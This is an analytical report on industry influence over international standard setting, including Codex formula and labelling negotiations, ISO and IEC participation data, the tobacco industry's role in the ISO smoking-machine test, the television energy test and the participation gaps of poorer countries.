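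Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and Helen Keller International wanted to limit free sugars to 10% of the available carbohydrates, because early exposure to sweet drinks may shape children's tastes and contribute to obesity. WHO's representative objected to wording that would allow sucrose and fructose "if needed". The United States opposed the ban on the two sugars, arguing that products not based on milk tend to taste bitter, that it knew of no scientific basis for the ban, and that nobody could enforce a rule about sweet taste. Australia and New Zealand also wanted to delete the ban, and Australia noted that it would make the rules for toddlers stricter than those for babies.

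The adopted text sets different sugar rules for the two age groups. For older infants, manufacturers should not add sucrose or fructose "unless needed as a carbohydrate source", and the two together may not exceed 20% of available carbohydrates. Since carbohydrates are capped at 14 grams per 100 kilocalories, a formula may contain up to 2.8 grams of these sugars. For young children, the committee had agreed by the end of 2019 to rule out added sucrose and fructose and to limit carbohydrates other than lactose to 2.5 grams out of a total of 12.5. This limit is also 20%, twice what the health advocates had asked for. But the United States had lost the argument over sucrose, and in 2023 it entered a reservation about the carbohydrate rules for products not based on milk.

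Both sides could find some merit in the final standard. BSNA (2023), a British association for makers of specialist nutrition products, said the new balance of protein, fat and carbohydrates better reflected young children's needs. One observer told the Commission that the standard would help a market for unnecessary products grow, but accepted that a market of this size needed rules.

The EU, Norway and Switzerland also objected on health grounds, stating that the maximum for vitamin A in the young children's product was so high that intakes would exceed the tolerable upper level. If they are right, the limit does not serve the public interest. But research on the negotiation focused on labelling, protein and sugar and does not show who wanted this limit, so it could reflect industry influence or an ordinary scientific disagreement.

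### Warning labels on the front of the package

Some governments require or encourage a simple nutrition label on the front of packaged food. Chile uses warnings such as "high in sugar", and Australia gives products a star rating. According to *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025), countries have complained in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade about almost every proposal for a mandatory label that interprets the nutrition facts for shoppers. They often asked whether the label agreed with Codex standards, which at the time contained little on the subject. New Codex guidelines could therefore protect such labels or make them much harder to defend.

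Costa Rica and New Zealand chaired the electronic working group that prepared the draft. Its first round included 40 countries and 20 observers, 14 of them industry organisations and four of them consumer or public health groups. Boatwright and colleagues list Costa Rica among the countries whose only delegate at the labelling committee was an industry representative at some point between 2016 and 2023. They do not say that the delegate helped chair the group, but the overlap deserves more investigation than the overall percentages.

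Industry bodies wanted labels to include favorable information, such as low salt or added vitamins. The Institute of Food Technologists, an observer, asked for "constructive nutritional help, not warnings". Others argued that warnings would frighten shoppers and discriminate against certain foods. The EU, 13 countries and six observers opposed stand-alone "high in" messages. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, wanted the definition to include warnings. It also argued that governments had to be able to require discouraging labels, because companies were unlikely to use them voluntarily.

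The guidelines Codex adopted in 2021 let governments make labels voluntary or mandatory. They don't mention warnings, but their definition of a label is broad enough to cover warnings because it includes text or graphics about individual nutrients. Under the guidelines, "scientifically valid consumer research" should support the format, and governments should lead the work and consult companies and other interested parties. An earlier draft had called for governments to collaborate with these parties. The committee also rejected an EU proposal that labels be "objective and non-discriminatory". Industry bodies had called warnings discriminatory, so the phrase would have given opponents an argument against them in trade disputes.

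The exclusion of infant and follow-up formula from the guidelines shows how hard it is to infer influence from a match between a request and a result. ISDI wanted foods for special dietary uses exempted because a label might discriminate against them. IBFAN also wanted no such labels on formula, but for the opposite reason, that a favourable rating could serve as advertising. It preferred warnings. The committee excluded formula, so both organisations got what they had asked for. ISDI's side was less successful with canned baby food and processed cereals. Some members and industry groups had sought exemptions for these too, but the committee left such cases to national governments.

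Researchers disagree about who won the negotiations. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that arguments from rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had a disproportionate influence on the guidelines. Shats and colleagues call the same guidelines an important victory for public health over industry influence. The adopted wording supports Shats and colleagues on the questions that mattered most to a government with a mandatory label. Two of them, Anne-Marie Thow and Alexandra Jones, had not expected Codex to resist industry. During the negotiations, they and other colleagues warned in *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* (2020) that industry's heavy involvement put public health goals at risk.

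"Victory" still overstates the result a little. Shats works for UNICEF, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, and reformers have reasons to publicise a success. Public health groups wanted flexible guidelines so that countries could experiment, but the International Dairy Federation had also asked the committee to keep the principles "high level and not too specific". The guidelines do not recommend warnings, and a country that prefers a weak voluntary label can cite them too. Governments have continued to raise much the same complaints in the WTO as they did before 2021.

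### From attendance to influence

For *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (2019), Thow, Jones and colleagues interviewed 28 people between July 2017 and April 2018 to find out how influence works in Codex. The interviewees included staff of international organisations, academics, campaigners and officials from six national Codex offices. All those from public health described industry as strongly influential. They mentioned its lobbying of national governments, its seats in national delegations and its better knowledge of what a Codex text would mean in practice. One had been told to take her case to health officials, while companies were talking to trade and industry officials, who had more influence. Two interviewees from Latin America described corrupt attempts to stop policies against unhealthy food.

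The officials from the national Codex offices said that industry representatives did not influence decisions. They had reason to defend their independence, just as the campaigners had reason to blame industry for their defeats. Nobody from industry agreed to an interview. The interviews also ended more than three years before Codex adopted the guidelines, so they can suggest how companies might influence a text but cannot show that companies changed this one.

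Comparisons of arguments and outcomes cannot show where a government's position came from. Boatwright and colleagues classified positions as commercial or pro-health according to the arguments participants made, which is a sensible way to describe a debate. But a government that asked for harmonised labels to reduce trade costs counted as commercial whether or not a company had spoken to it. The committee's reports also do not identify which 12 countries supported warnings and which 14 opposed them.

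Several of the researchers are also committed to reform. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded Boatwright and colleagues as part of a wider programme on ultra-processed foods. WHO paid for research on the dispute over sugar limits in the formula negotiations, in which its own representative argued for tighter limits. This matters little for the attendance figures, which anyone can check against the published lists, but more for judgements about whether an argument was sincere or a cover for commercial interests.

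No study of either negotiation has compared it with a similar one in which industry was less involved. The formula dispute offers a weak substitute, because the industry's share of delegates stayed about the same from 2015 to 2019 while its success varied from issue to issue. The dairy federation lost on protein, where formula makers wanted something different and a public agency had done its own research. Opponents of a ban on cross-promotion did better. The main trade associations and several large exporting countries were on the same side, and the ban's supporters had no Codex definition to rely on. Three disputes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that unity among companies and the lack of independent evidence matter more than the number of seats.

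The removal of the term "cross-promotion" is probably the best candidate in this record for industry influence on a Codex text. The objection was in writing, ISDI and its allies had argued for the change over several years, and the wording became closer to what they wanted. But governments made the decisive concessions, some of those governments had no company staff in their delegations, and the United States or the EU might have objected even if ISDI had not attended. Checking this would require the papers in which these governments settled their positions before the session, which governments seldom publish.

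## Industry in ISO committees: attendance and effects on the text

Codex publishes lists of its participants, but ISO has no comparable public record of who attends its committees. The evidence on ISO therefore comes from a few researchers. Some obtained attendance lists or voting data, one joined the committees himself, and others read documents that companies had been forced to release in lawsuits.

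### Consultants and certifiers in the environmental committee

Morikawa and Morrison (2004) studied Technical Committee 207, which writes ISO 14001 and related standards on environmental management. They wrote their report, *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, for the Pacific Institute, a Californian research organisation. They used the attendance lists of the committee's annual plenary meetings from 1997 to 2003, leaving out 1998 because that list gave no affiliations. They sorted the 2,560 participants at the six remaining meetings by employer, searching the internet where a list was unclear. They did the same for the 91 registered delegates of a newer committee on water services.

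| Group | Environmental management, 1997–2003 | Water services, to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 26% |
| Standards bodies | 21% | 37% |
| Consultants and registrars | 18% | 6% |
| Government | 10% | 18% |
| Research | 9% | 7% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3% | 5% |
| Other or unidentified | 7% | 1% |

In the environmental committee, almost 40% of participants were consultants, standards-body staff or registrars, which are companies that audit an organisation and certify that it follows a standard. This group, which Morikawa and Morrison called the "standards industry", outnumbered participants from industry. The finding surprised them because outsiders tend to see ISO as led by industry.

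The survey applied the label to staff of a national standards body even when the body was a government agency. Such staff made up most of the delegates in poorer regions, and many were officials with no commercial interest. But some standards bodies run certification businesses, and the survey put their auditors in the same category. The true share of people with a commercial interest in certification and advice was therefore between 18% and 39%.

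Industry's share fell a little in the last three meetings, but these took place in developing countries, which tend to send officials and standards-body staff. Most of the drafting happens in working groups rather than plenary meetings, and the survey did not count who sat in the working groups.

Manufacturers want standards that cost little to follow, but the certifiers and consultants who serve them gain from standards that many customers demand and that take some effort to apply. Certifiers earn money from every audit, and consultants from every client who cannot manage the standard alone. Revisions such as the 2026 edition of ISO 14001 also bring them work. They see how dozens of organisations apply a standard, so their advice to a committee can be valuable as well as self-interested.

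Consultants and registrars made up only 6% of the water committee's delegates. Morikawa and Morrison explain that nobody expected the water standards to lead to certification. The difference between the two committees is what one would expect if these businesses join committees whose standards are likely to bring them certification work, though two committees are too few to prove that they do.

### ISO 14001 and the missing level of performance

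Manufacturers and certifiers do share an interest in avoiding requirements that many of their customers or colleagues would fail. ISO 14001 contains no such requirement. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an environmental policy, work out how its activities affect the environment, set its own objectives and check its progress. It must also commit to obeying the law, preventing pollution and improving continually. But the standard sets no limit on emissions or waste. Two paper mills that make the same product can both hold the certificate even if one discharges twice as much into the river as the other, provided that each has a working management system.

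Critics object that the certificate misleads people. A customer may take it to mean that a factory is clean, and governments have used it as a criterion in public purchasing, which rewards companies for having a procedure. Defenders reply that no single limit could apply to both a bank and a steelworks, that legislators should set limits, and that a company has to measure its pollution before it can reduce it.

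The defenders are right that a universal limit would be impracticable, but the critics have a better case on disclosure. The EU's 1993 eco-management and audit scheme also sets no general level of performance, but it requires participants to publish an independently verified environmental statement. ISO 14001 requires an organisation to make its policy available to the public, but not its results. A stricter model that would have worked for any kind of organisation therefore already existed when the committee finished the first edition in 1996.

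That does not show that companies captured the text. The Pacific Institute's attendance figures start in 1997, after the first edition had come out, so they don't cover the people who wrote it. The earlier drafts and comments would be needed to check whether companies had asked to keep their results private. ISO may also usually leave out performance levels in such fields. The water committee planned a system of performance indicators "without setting any target values or thresholds", although few of its delegates were certifiers. But 26 of its delegates were from France, home of two of the world's largest private water companies, which might not have welcomed targets either.

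### Who speaks and who votes

Attendance lists also don't show which delegates dominate the discussion and which stay silent. For *Who influences standardisation processes?*, Ingvarson (2025) took part in almost a hundred meetings and other activities of international, European and Swedish groups on risk management and related subjects between 2020 and 2023. He told the other members that he was studying them. He counted every spoken or written contribution in one group, which held 38 online meetings to decide whether ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, needed revision.

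Ingvarson recorded 1,784 contributions by 49 participants from 15 countries. The five most active people made 46% of them and the top ten made 72%. People who spoke fluent English averaged 2.4 contributions per meeting, compared with 1.0 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Men spoke slightly more than women, and people from English-speaking countries slightly more than people from elsewhere, but these differences could have been due to chance. Ingvarson judged each person's fluency himself, and people who talked a lot may have seemed more fluent to him.

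His field notes suggest how speaking in meetings can lead to influence. Experienced members sometimes closed a discussion by saying that another committee had already dealt with the subject, even when this was not entirely true. A sound proposal could be well received and fail later because nobody was there to argue for it. Chairs decided what the group discussed and for how long, and some opened a debate by announcing their own position. The count leaves out the convenor and the secretary, who may have been the most influential participants.

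The study provides less evidence about industry. Small private companies, often consultancies, were over-represented in some groups, but Ingvarson could not confirm each person's affiliation, and he did not analyse contributions by employer or trace any into a standard. His figures do show why a committee with a fair mix of members may still hear mostly from a few.

Alshadafan (2023), in *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, gained access to the internal voting records of the IEC, ISO's sister organisation for electrical technology, from January 2000 to August 2019. He examined whether developing countries had become more active after the IEC introduced measures to include them, and what explained the differences between countries.

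To look for trends, Alshadafan compared the number of votes a country cast in each month with the number in every later month. This method, the Mann–Kendall test, adds one to a score when the later figure is higher and subtracts one when it is lower:

S = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), for all months i < j

Over 236 months there are 27,730 such comparisons. A large positive S indicates a steady rise, but S does not measure how steep the rise is, so he also calculated the change per month between each pair of months, (xⱼ − xᵢ)/(j − i), and took the median. A country that cast 2, 3 and 5 votes in successive months would have changes of 1, 2 and 1.5, and a median of 1.5.

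Voting rose significantly in 38 of 49 developing countries. But more than half of those 38 cast fewer than ten votes a month on average, and most of the growth came from a few emerging economies. Rich countries cast 95% of the votes against drafts. A vote against a draft must include a technical justification, so it takes more expertise than a vote in favour.

Alshadafan then used a regression with 1,143 observations, each covering one country in one year, to test whether voting rose with national income per head and with exports of electrical goods. He concluded that both economic power and the strength of the relevant industry drive participation. This is consistent with companies supplying the experts and paying for their time. The IEC reported in 2000 that people from industry ran 81% of its committee secretariats. The voting records identify only countries, and they cannot show whether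 a company or a ministry decided a country's vote, or whether the vote changed a draft.

### How cigarette makers shaped their own test

The tobacco industry is the exception to this lack of evidence about intentions and effects, because settlements of lawsuits by American states required cigarette companies to publish their internal documents. Bialous and Yach (2001), in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, searched these documents for references to ISO and to the people who worked on its tobacco standards.

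In ISO's test for tar and nicotine, a smoking machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs the pad in its holder before and after smoking, then subtracts the water and nicotine from the weight gained to get the tar. *Analysis of nicotine, tar, carbon monoxide, total particulate matter*, a study of cigarettes from India and Myanmar, used these settings.

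The smoking machine puffs on every cigarette in the same way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and dilute the smoke, so the machine records less tar. According to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco on the Tar, Nicotine*, people who smoke these "light" cigarettes generally do not inhale less smoke, because they adjust their smoking to get the nicotine they want. They take larger, longer and more frequent puffs, and their lips or fingers cover some of the holes.

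Barclay, a British American Tobacco brand, took this furthest. Air entered through four channels around the filter, which a smoker's lips inevitably blocked in part. The company advertised 1 milligram of tar, but the cigarette delivered 5 milligrams with the channels blocked. Its rival Philip Morris protested, and the two companies disputed the test at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China between 1985 and 1988. British American Tobacco argued that all ventilated cigarettes delivered more to people than to machines, so Barclay should not be treated differently. In 1989 the companies agreed that the industry would develop a separate method for channelled filters and leave the method for conventional ones unchanged.

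CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies and state monopolies, did much of the scientific work for ISO's tobacco committee. It also proposed methods that the committee turned into standards, in at least one case with no technical change. In the early 1990s, a Philip Morris employee wrote of "two international organizations controlled by the industry: CORESTA and ISO". He estimated that industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee, and thought CORESTA should do all the technical work and ISO should endorse it. The committee's chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

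The clearest evidence of an effect on the text concerns the European Community's limit of 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette, adopted in 1990. Philip Morris had expected the limit since 1988. According to a 1993 memo by one of its managers, Manuel Bourlas, the company assembled a team from 23 markets and spent three years harmonising the national tests. The resulting "new ISO" method lowered tar readings by about 1 milligram at the 16-milligram level. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5, though Bourlas wrote that "no product change ever took place".

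This one account describes the company's intention, its action, the change in the method and the benefit. The public also lost, because the same cigarette passed a legal limit meant to reduce tar. A manager describing his own project may exaggerate his success, but the documents as a whole come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test of capture than anything in the Codex record.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputes much of this. He wrote the paper in 2001 as a reply to Bialous and Yach, and a tobacco research institute published it. Baker points out that a US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, specified the first standard machine test in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its own. He says that later national methods gave tar readings that differed by about 10%, and that ISO harmonised them in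 1991 after many comparisons between laboratories. He also says that the test was meant only to compare brands under identical conditions, and that public health scientists themselves had called for cigarettes with less tar.

Baker's chronology weakens the claim that the industry invented the test, and a machine test of this sort would probably have existed without ISO. But with differences of 10%, a company could still prefer the version that gave lower readings, so honest laboratory work could have coexisted with the strategy in the Bourlas memo. The test is also flawed as a way to rank brands. A ranking is fair only if the machine errs by a similar amount for each brand, and Barclay's reading rose fivefold when the channels were blocked.

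### What health bodies did about it

Health authorities had helped give the machine readings credibility. Australia published machine measurements from 1967 and had tar levels printed on packets until 2006. In 2000 the EU began work on a lower tar limit, again using the ISO method, although health groups had objected. EU officials cited the lack of another international standard.

A WHO-sponsored meeting in Oslo in February 2000 recommended taking tar and nicotine figures off packets and banning words such as "light" and "mild". It also urged governments to stop treating low readings as a way to reduce harm. Canada required a second set of measurements under more intense smoking. A WHO study group later went further and concluded that the ISO test "should be banned and replaced" (quoted in *A critique of the WHO TobReg's "Advisory Note" report*). *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography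 from a One-Week Natural Environment Study* reports that the test lost its official standing in the United States in 2008 because it failed to represent how people smoke.

In 2018, ISO published a more demanding method, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked (*Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*). It draws 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 in the older test. Blocking the holes removes the most obvious way of designing a cigarette to suit the machine, though no fixed routine can reproduce what each smoker inhales.

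The new method has not replaced the old one. Laboratories still use the older settings, as in the study of cigarettes from India and Myanmar. The EU's 2014 directive on tobacco products kept ISO's older methods for its legal limits, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld that provision against a challenge begun by Dutch anti-smoking campaigners. More than twenty years after the Oslo meeting, the EU was still using a test that experts had rejected to decide which cigarettes could be sold. Replacing a method specified in a legal limit means reopening the limit, which manufacturers have good reason to resist.

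### Is tobacco typical?

IEC 62087, the standard for measuring how much electricity a television uses, is a useful comparison because televisions are ordinary products and nobody suspects their makers of hiding a deadly hazard. Alshadafan used 59 internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how the IEC wrote it. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers argued that existing tests overstated the consumption of the new flat screens because the tests did not account for the brightness of a typical picture. They offered to help American and European regulators develop a better test within the IEC.

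The main promoter of plasma screens worked out how to measure the average brightness of broadcasts. He estimated a worldwide figure from data for five countries and edited the ten-minute video that the television plays during the test. Seven of the committee's 30 national members submitted all 471 comments. No consumer or environmental organisation took part. One participant told Alshadafan that he settled his country's position by consulting his company, "as they are the ones paying me".

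American and European energy labels came to rely on the test, run with each television on its factory settings. A Portuguese consumer association later found that many manufacturers were supplying sets with dim default pictures, which earned them a better label. Buyers turned up the brightness, which in some tests raised consumption to as much as 50% above the figure on the label. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the cost of the extra electricity at $1.2 billion in the United States alone.

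The television case closely resembles the cigarette test. In both, manufacturers did much of the technical work on the international method for testing their own product, governments attached legal consequences to the results, and the product could be adjusted to suit the test. But for televisions, Alshadafan found no document showing that manufacturers planned the dim screens when they wrote the standard, though the minutes of important technical meetings were missing. The requirement to test at factory settings also came more from the labelling rules than from the IEC text. The case is good evidence that industry controlled the process and that the result served the public badly, but it does not establish that companies intended that result.

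There is less evidence about the tobacco industry's influence on committees it had to share with other interests. Bialous and Yach report that cigarette companies were also interested in ISO's work on indoor air, where they hoped to present ventilation as an alternative to smoking bans. A campaign page, *Big Tobacco's Influence on the International Organization for Standardization*, alleges that the companies placed allies in decision-making positions there. It also states that ISO invites no public comment, although national bodies hold consultations on drafts. Neither source traces a passage in the air quality standard to a company's request.

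Tobacco was unusual in two ways that made capture easier. The companies' interests conflicted directly with their customers' health, and for a long time few outsiders had the equipment or the wish to challenge their methods. By 1996 government laboratories were pressing for more say in the committee, but CORESTA planned to settle a method for hand-rolled cigarettes first and invite them only to validate it. Many other standards have business customers who want an honest test and can afford to send their own engineers. Televisions were an intermediate case. Their buyers had no engineers on the committee, but consumer laboratories could check the label with an electricity meter and exposed the problem within a few years.

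How the evidence became public also distorts the comparison. Researchers could study the cigarette makers' intentions because smoking did enough harm to prompt the lawsuits that released the companies' papers. An industry that does less harm is less likely to face such lawsuits, so its memos tend to stay private whether or not they contain anything similar. The lack of another Bourlas memo is therefore weak evidence that other industries behave better. The tobacco companies were probably extreme in how far they went and how candidly they described it, but the television case suggests that tobacco was not the only industry to do the technical work on a test itself and have an international committee adopt it.

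## Why some countries write standards and others adopt them

Most national members of the IEC's television committee did not comment on its test, although they had the right to. Calling a country "under-represented" may mean that it does not belong to the organisation, that it belongs but sends nobody, that its delegate arrives without a position to defend, or that its people never run a committee or edit a draft. These gaps differ greatly in size, and closing one may not narrow the others.

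The best current figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, the first edition to deal with standards. The bank and ISO surveyed ISO's 173 members between March and June 2025, and 116 replied. The results appear in two short World Bank chapters, *International Standards Development Organizations* and *National Standards Bodies* (2025).

Only 13 of the 24 low-income members replied. Members with too few staff to follow committees may also be too busy to answer a survey, so the true figures for poor countries could be lower. ISO helped to run the survey and its secretary-general sat on the report's advisory panel, but the results do not make ISO look good.

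| | Low income | Lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO members | 24 | 42 | 47 | 60 |
| Members that answered the survey | 13 | 28 | 34 | 41 |
| ISO and IEC committees joined in 2024, average (median) | 20 (3) | 41 (5) | 125 (48) | 228 (70) |
| Delegates sent to ISO plenary meetings in 2024, average (median) | 9 (1) | 14 (3) | 65 (5) | 525 (58) |
| Private-sector share of delegates | 20% | 16% | 23% | 57% |
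| Median annual budget of the national body | $2.1m | $2.0m | $2.4m | $13.2m |

### Four gaps of different sizes

The gap between richer and poorer countries is smallest in membership. Many poorer countries joined ISO around 1993, as governments prepared for the creation of the WTO. But 43 of ISO's 173 members are "correspondent" or "subscriber" members, which have no part in governing the organisation.

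Attendance differs far more. The World Bank reports that high-income countries sit on 84% of ISO's technical committees and low-income countries on 7%. Both percentages are probably too high. They match the averages in the table divided by ISO's 270 technical committees, but those averages also cover the IEC and apparently subcommittees, of which ISO alone has 509. The medians better describe an ordinary country. The median high-income country joins 70 committees and is absent from most of them, while the median low-income country joins three. The median upper-middle-income country sends five delegates, but a few very active countries raise that group's average to 65.

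The delegate counts cover plenary meetings only, and the survey gives no figures by income for ISO's 2,556 working groups.

The gap also varies by subject. Low-income countries make up 13.1% of the countries on ISO's food and agriculture committees but only 1.4% of those on its committees for information technology, graphics and photography, where high-income countries make up 85.8%. Industry supplies most of the members in both fields.

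Companies provide 57% of the delegates from rich countries, whereas staff of the national standards body make up nearly half of those from poor countries. Much of the difference in participation between countries therefore comes from their companies, and a count of delegates by country partly measures industry's presence.

The capacity to prepare a position depends heavily on these outside experts. National bodies in low-income countries average 331 employees, against 161 in high-income countries, but only 18% of them work on developing standards, compared with 36%. Most of the other staff in low-income countries test and certify products. Multiplying the averages gives about 60 people developing standards in each case. In high-income countries they mostly organise the work of engineers paid by companies, while in low-income countries they often write the standards themselves.

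Selling standards also helps pay for the work in rich countries. Sales provide 38% of national standards bodies' income there, compared with 2% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is open to anyone, but openness alone has not balanced participation across regions. It makes decisions by email, partly to spare people the cost of travel, yet 80% of its 7,831 participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on its work, and the IETF estimates that people need 15 to 20 years to feel that they understand its processes well.

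*Levelling the Standardization Playing Field in a Globalized Digital Economy* (Srivastava and Mainwaring, 2022) describes countries that attend meetings for years without proposing anything. It argues that commenting on others' drafts is not enough once the regular members have formed their networks. Srivastava and Mainwaring draw on their combined 60 years in standards work, which they describe in general terms to protect confidences. Their account is consistent with Ingvarson's count of who spoke in the risk management group, where a few fluent regulars did most of the talking.

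The gap in leadership is the hardest to measure. The World Bank gives no count of secretariats or convenors by income group, but it reports that standards come out three to four months sooner when a body from a high-income country runs the committee. That may reflect better-staffed secretariats, easier subjects, or members who already agree with one another. Each additional participating country, rich or poor, is associated with about three more days of work. If that relationship held, bringing in 20 more countries would add about two months to projects that typically take more than two years, a modest delay in return for wider participation.

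### What it costs to follow one committee

A worked example helps show which of these gaps money could close. The median low-income body spends $2.09 million a year and the median staff is 140, or roughly $15,000 per employee, including buildings and laboratories. Suppose such a body follows one ISO committee for three years, and one engineer spends a quarter of each working week on it, about as much time as regular IETF participants give. The fee, travel and laboratory figures below are assumptions, not published prices.

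| Cost | Basis | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| ISO membership | $12,000 a year, shared among three committees | $12,000 |
| Staff time | A quarter of one employee at $15,000 a year | $11,250 |
| Travel | One trip a year at $3,500 | $10,500 |
| Laboratory evidence | One set of tests | $20,000 |
| Total | | $53,750 |

The total is less than 1% of the body's budget over the three years, so a poor country can afford to follow a committee that matters to it. It can't afford to follow every committee, though, because joining 70, as the typical rich country does, would take nearly half of the budget at these prices.

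*The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview published by CEN-CENELEC, credits virtual meetings, among other measures, with making participation cheaper. In this case, they would save at most a fifth of the total cost. The tests cost nearly twice as much as the flights, and without them a delegate can question other people's data but not contribute any.

Suppose instead that a multinational with $10 billion in annual sales follows the same committee through eight national bodies. One lead engineer spends a quarter of the week on it, and a colleague in each of the other seven countries spends a tenth. At an assumed $150,000 a year for a full-time engineer, three years of their time costs $427,500, or about one dollar in every 70,000 of the company's sales over that period. The company can use the same laboratory results in all eight countries, and has probably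 already paid for them while developing its product.

This gives the company eight chances to make its argument, though not eight votes, since each mirror committee has other members, including competitors, and may reject the argument. The company also learns what eight countries are likely to say before their delegates meet. The World Bank warns that multinationals amplify their influence in this way. It cites reports that some large technology companies have done so on AI standards, even hiring local consultancies in countries where they have no offices.

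### Why money alone does not decide

American companies had the money to dominate ISO and the IEC but often did not. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, explains this by how well a country's own system for writing standards fits the international one, which they call institutional complementarity. A good fit lets companies hear of a proposal while they can still change it, and lets the country present one agreed position. When the fit is poor, even a company with money and excellent engineers may learn of a proposal only after others have settled its main features.

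ISO accepts only one member body per country, which suits most European systems. In Germany, for instance, a company that works with DIN on a national standard is already dealing with the organisation that represents Germany in ISO. The company can learn about ISO proposals and object to them through the same committees.

The American system developed around many private organisations that write standards for particular sectors and sometimes compete. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States in ISO, but engineers may do their technical work in ASTM International or in the bodies for automotive and electrical engineers. An American company can therefore be active in writing standards at home but have a weak connection to ISO.

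Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries about their involvement in ISO and IEC standards. European companies tended to learn of proposals earlier and take part more effectively, while American companies more often heard too late. Companies that got involved early tended to report more influence. The survey relied on companies' own accounts, and a company that lost an argument may prefer to blame late notice. It also compared rich countries only with one another, so it provides little evidence of how far good organisation can make up for poverty.

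The United States has one main private body that sets company accounting rules, backed by the securities regulator. This arrangement fits the international accounting board much better than the American system for product standards fits ISO. Büthe and Mattli found American companies better placed in international accounting standard setting than many companies in continental Europe. American wealth cannot explain the difference between accounting and product standards, because the country was rich in both cases.

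The weaker American role in ISO may also be partly a choice. ASTM has members in 150 countries, and more than 140 countries have adopted standards from its collection. A company that can spread its preferred standard through ASTM has less need of ISO. However, this does not explain why companies that wanted to take part heard late.

The theory needs some adjustment for poor countries. All the low-income bodies in the World Bank's survey are public, and a single public body looks well suited to ISO's structure. But 54% of them name a national standardisation strategy as an important influence on which committees they join, and 46% name direct government decisions, while in richer countries requests from industry matter most. A poor country may therefore have a clear channel to ISO but few companies able to send experts or evidence through it. Even where the channel works, the country's position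 may be mainly industry's. Srivastava and Mainwaring describe governments and companies in industrialised countries agreeing on joint strategies before a meeting, which makes a country effective but doesn't ensure that its position is balanced.

South Korea passed laws on measurement and industrial standards in 1961 and favoured certified products in government purchasing, which gave companies a reason to care about standards. Between 1996 and 2014, private bodies gained a larger role in drafting, and the country took a greater part in ISO and the IEC. The World Bank presents this as a move from adopting standards to writing them. Korea's industries also grew greatly over the same decades, so the effect of better institutions cannot be separated from that of more money in this case.

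### What absent countries lose

A committee can't allow for conditions that nobody has described to it. When national bodies modify an international standard, they most often cite the local climate as the reason, rather than an inability to comply. A delegate from a hot or humid country could raise the problem during drafting with only a comment and some test data. After publication, the country has to write its own variant, and its manufacturers may need to make one version of a product for home and another for export.

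According to the World Bank, low-income countries that cannot implement a standard or test against it tend not to adopt it, while richer ones are more likely to write a less demanding version. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, compared with 12,000 in Germany. Most Ethiopian companies may therefore be unable to meet a requirement for regular audits that seems routine to a German delegate.

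European retailers created GLOBALG.A.P., a private standard for good farming practice, and growers who supply them may need to meet it to sell their crops. In Kenya, many domestic producers could not meet its requirements. The World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket* describes efforts there to offer simplified requirements, so that farmers could improve gradually and prepare for full compliance.

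The simplified version helps farmers learn and reach some markets, but it does not oblige a foreign supermarket to accept their crops. GLOBALG.A.P. is not an ISO standard, and the Kenyan case does not show that more Kenyan participation would have changed the text. European buyers might have insisted on the same requirements even if Kenyan growers had taken part. Participation would have given the growers notice and a chance to ask for an entry level before the buyers made full compliance a condition of sale.

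Countries that don't send delegates also lose what those delegates would have learned. A finished standard contains the agreed requirement, but usually not the failed tests and rejected alternatives behind it. Someone who followed the debate knows which parts of the text rest on good evidence and which are compromises, and can use that knowledge to advise a regulator at home. The World Bank says this knowledge too often stays with the individual delegate.

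The bank also found that a standard is more likely to be among a country's five bestsellers if the country helped develop it. This is weak evidence that participation leads to use, because national bodies are likely to join committees whose standards their companies already expect to need.

### The case for adopting

A poor country does well to let others draft most standards. A finished ISO standard contains years of expert work, and adopting it costs a national body far less than following the committee's work. Exporters also avoid a second set of tests when their country uses the same text as its trading partners. The case for adoption is strongest for standards that make products work together, such as freight container sizes, because a country gains little from having its own size even if its engineers could design a better one.

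Adopting standards can also protect a country against capture by its own industry. About half of the national standards bodies in low- and middle-income countries regard adoption as a way to avoid lobbying by domestic companies. A small country may have one cement producer, which is well connected and employs the only cement engineers. If the standards body writes its own cement standard, that company will probably draft it. An imported standard may reflect foreign companies' interests, but the local producer did not write it, and experts from other countries have at least examined it.

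The World Bank combines these considerations in a sequence of adapting, aligning and authoring standards. A country with little capacity first adapts international standards to what its companies can meet and its officials can enforce. As its capacity grows, it aligns its domestic rules with the international standards, and later it takes a larger part in writing new ones. A country can be at different stages in different fields. Ethiopia is writing standards for teff, its local grain, while adapting others, and India is leading work on low-voltage electrification while adapting standards for fuel efficiency.

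The sequence is a sensible guide to spending, but the bank itself points out a risk in the first step, adapting international standards for the home market. Once a country starts to relax a standard, domestic industry may capture the process and make the weaker version permanent. The bank therefore treats adaptation as a last resort, for cases where companies' capacity cannot yet be strengthened. That advice is hard to follow in the poorest countries, where companies' capacity is usually weak.

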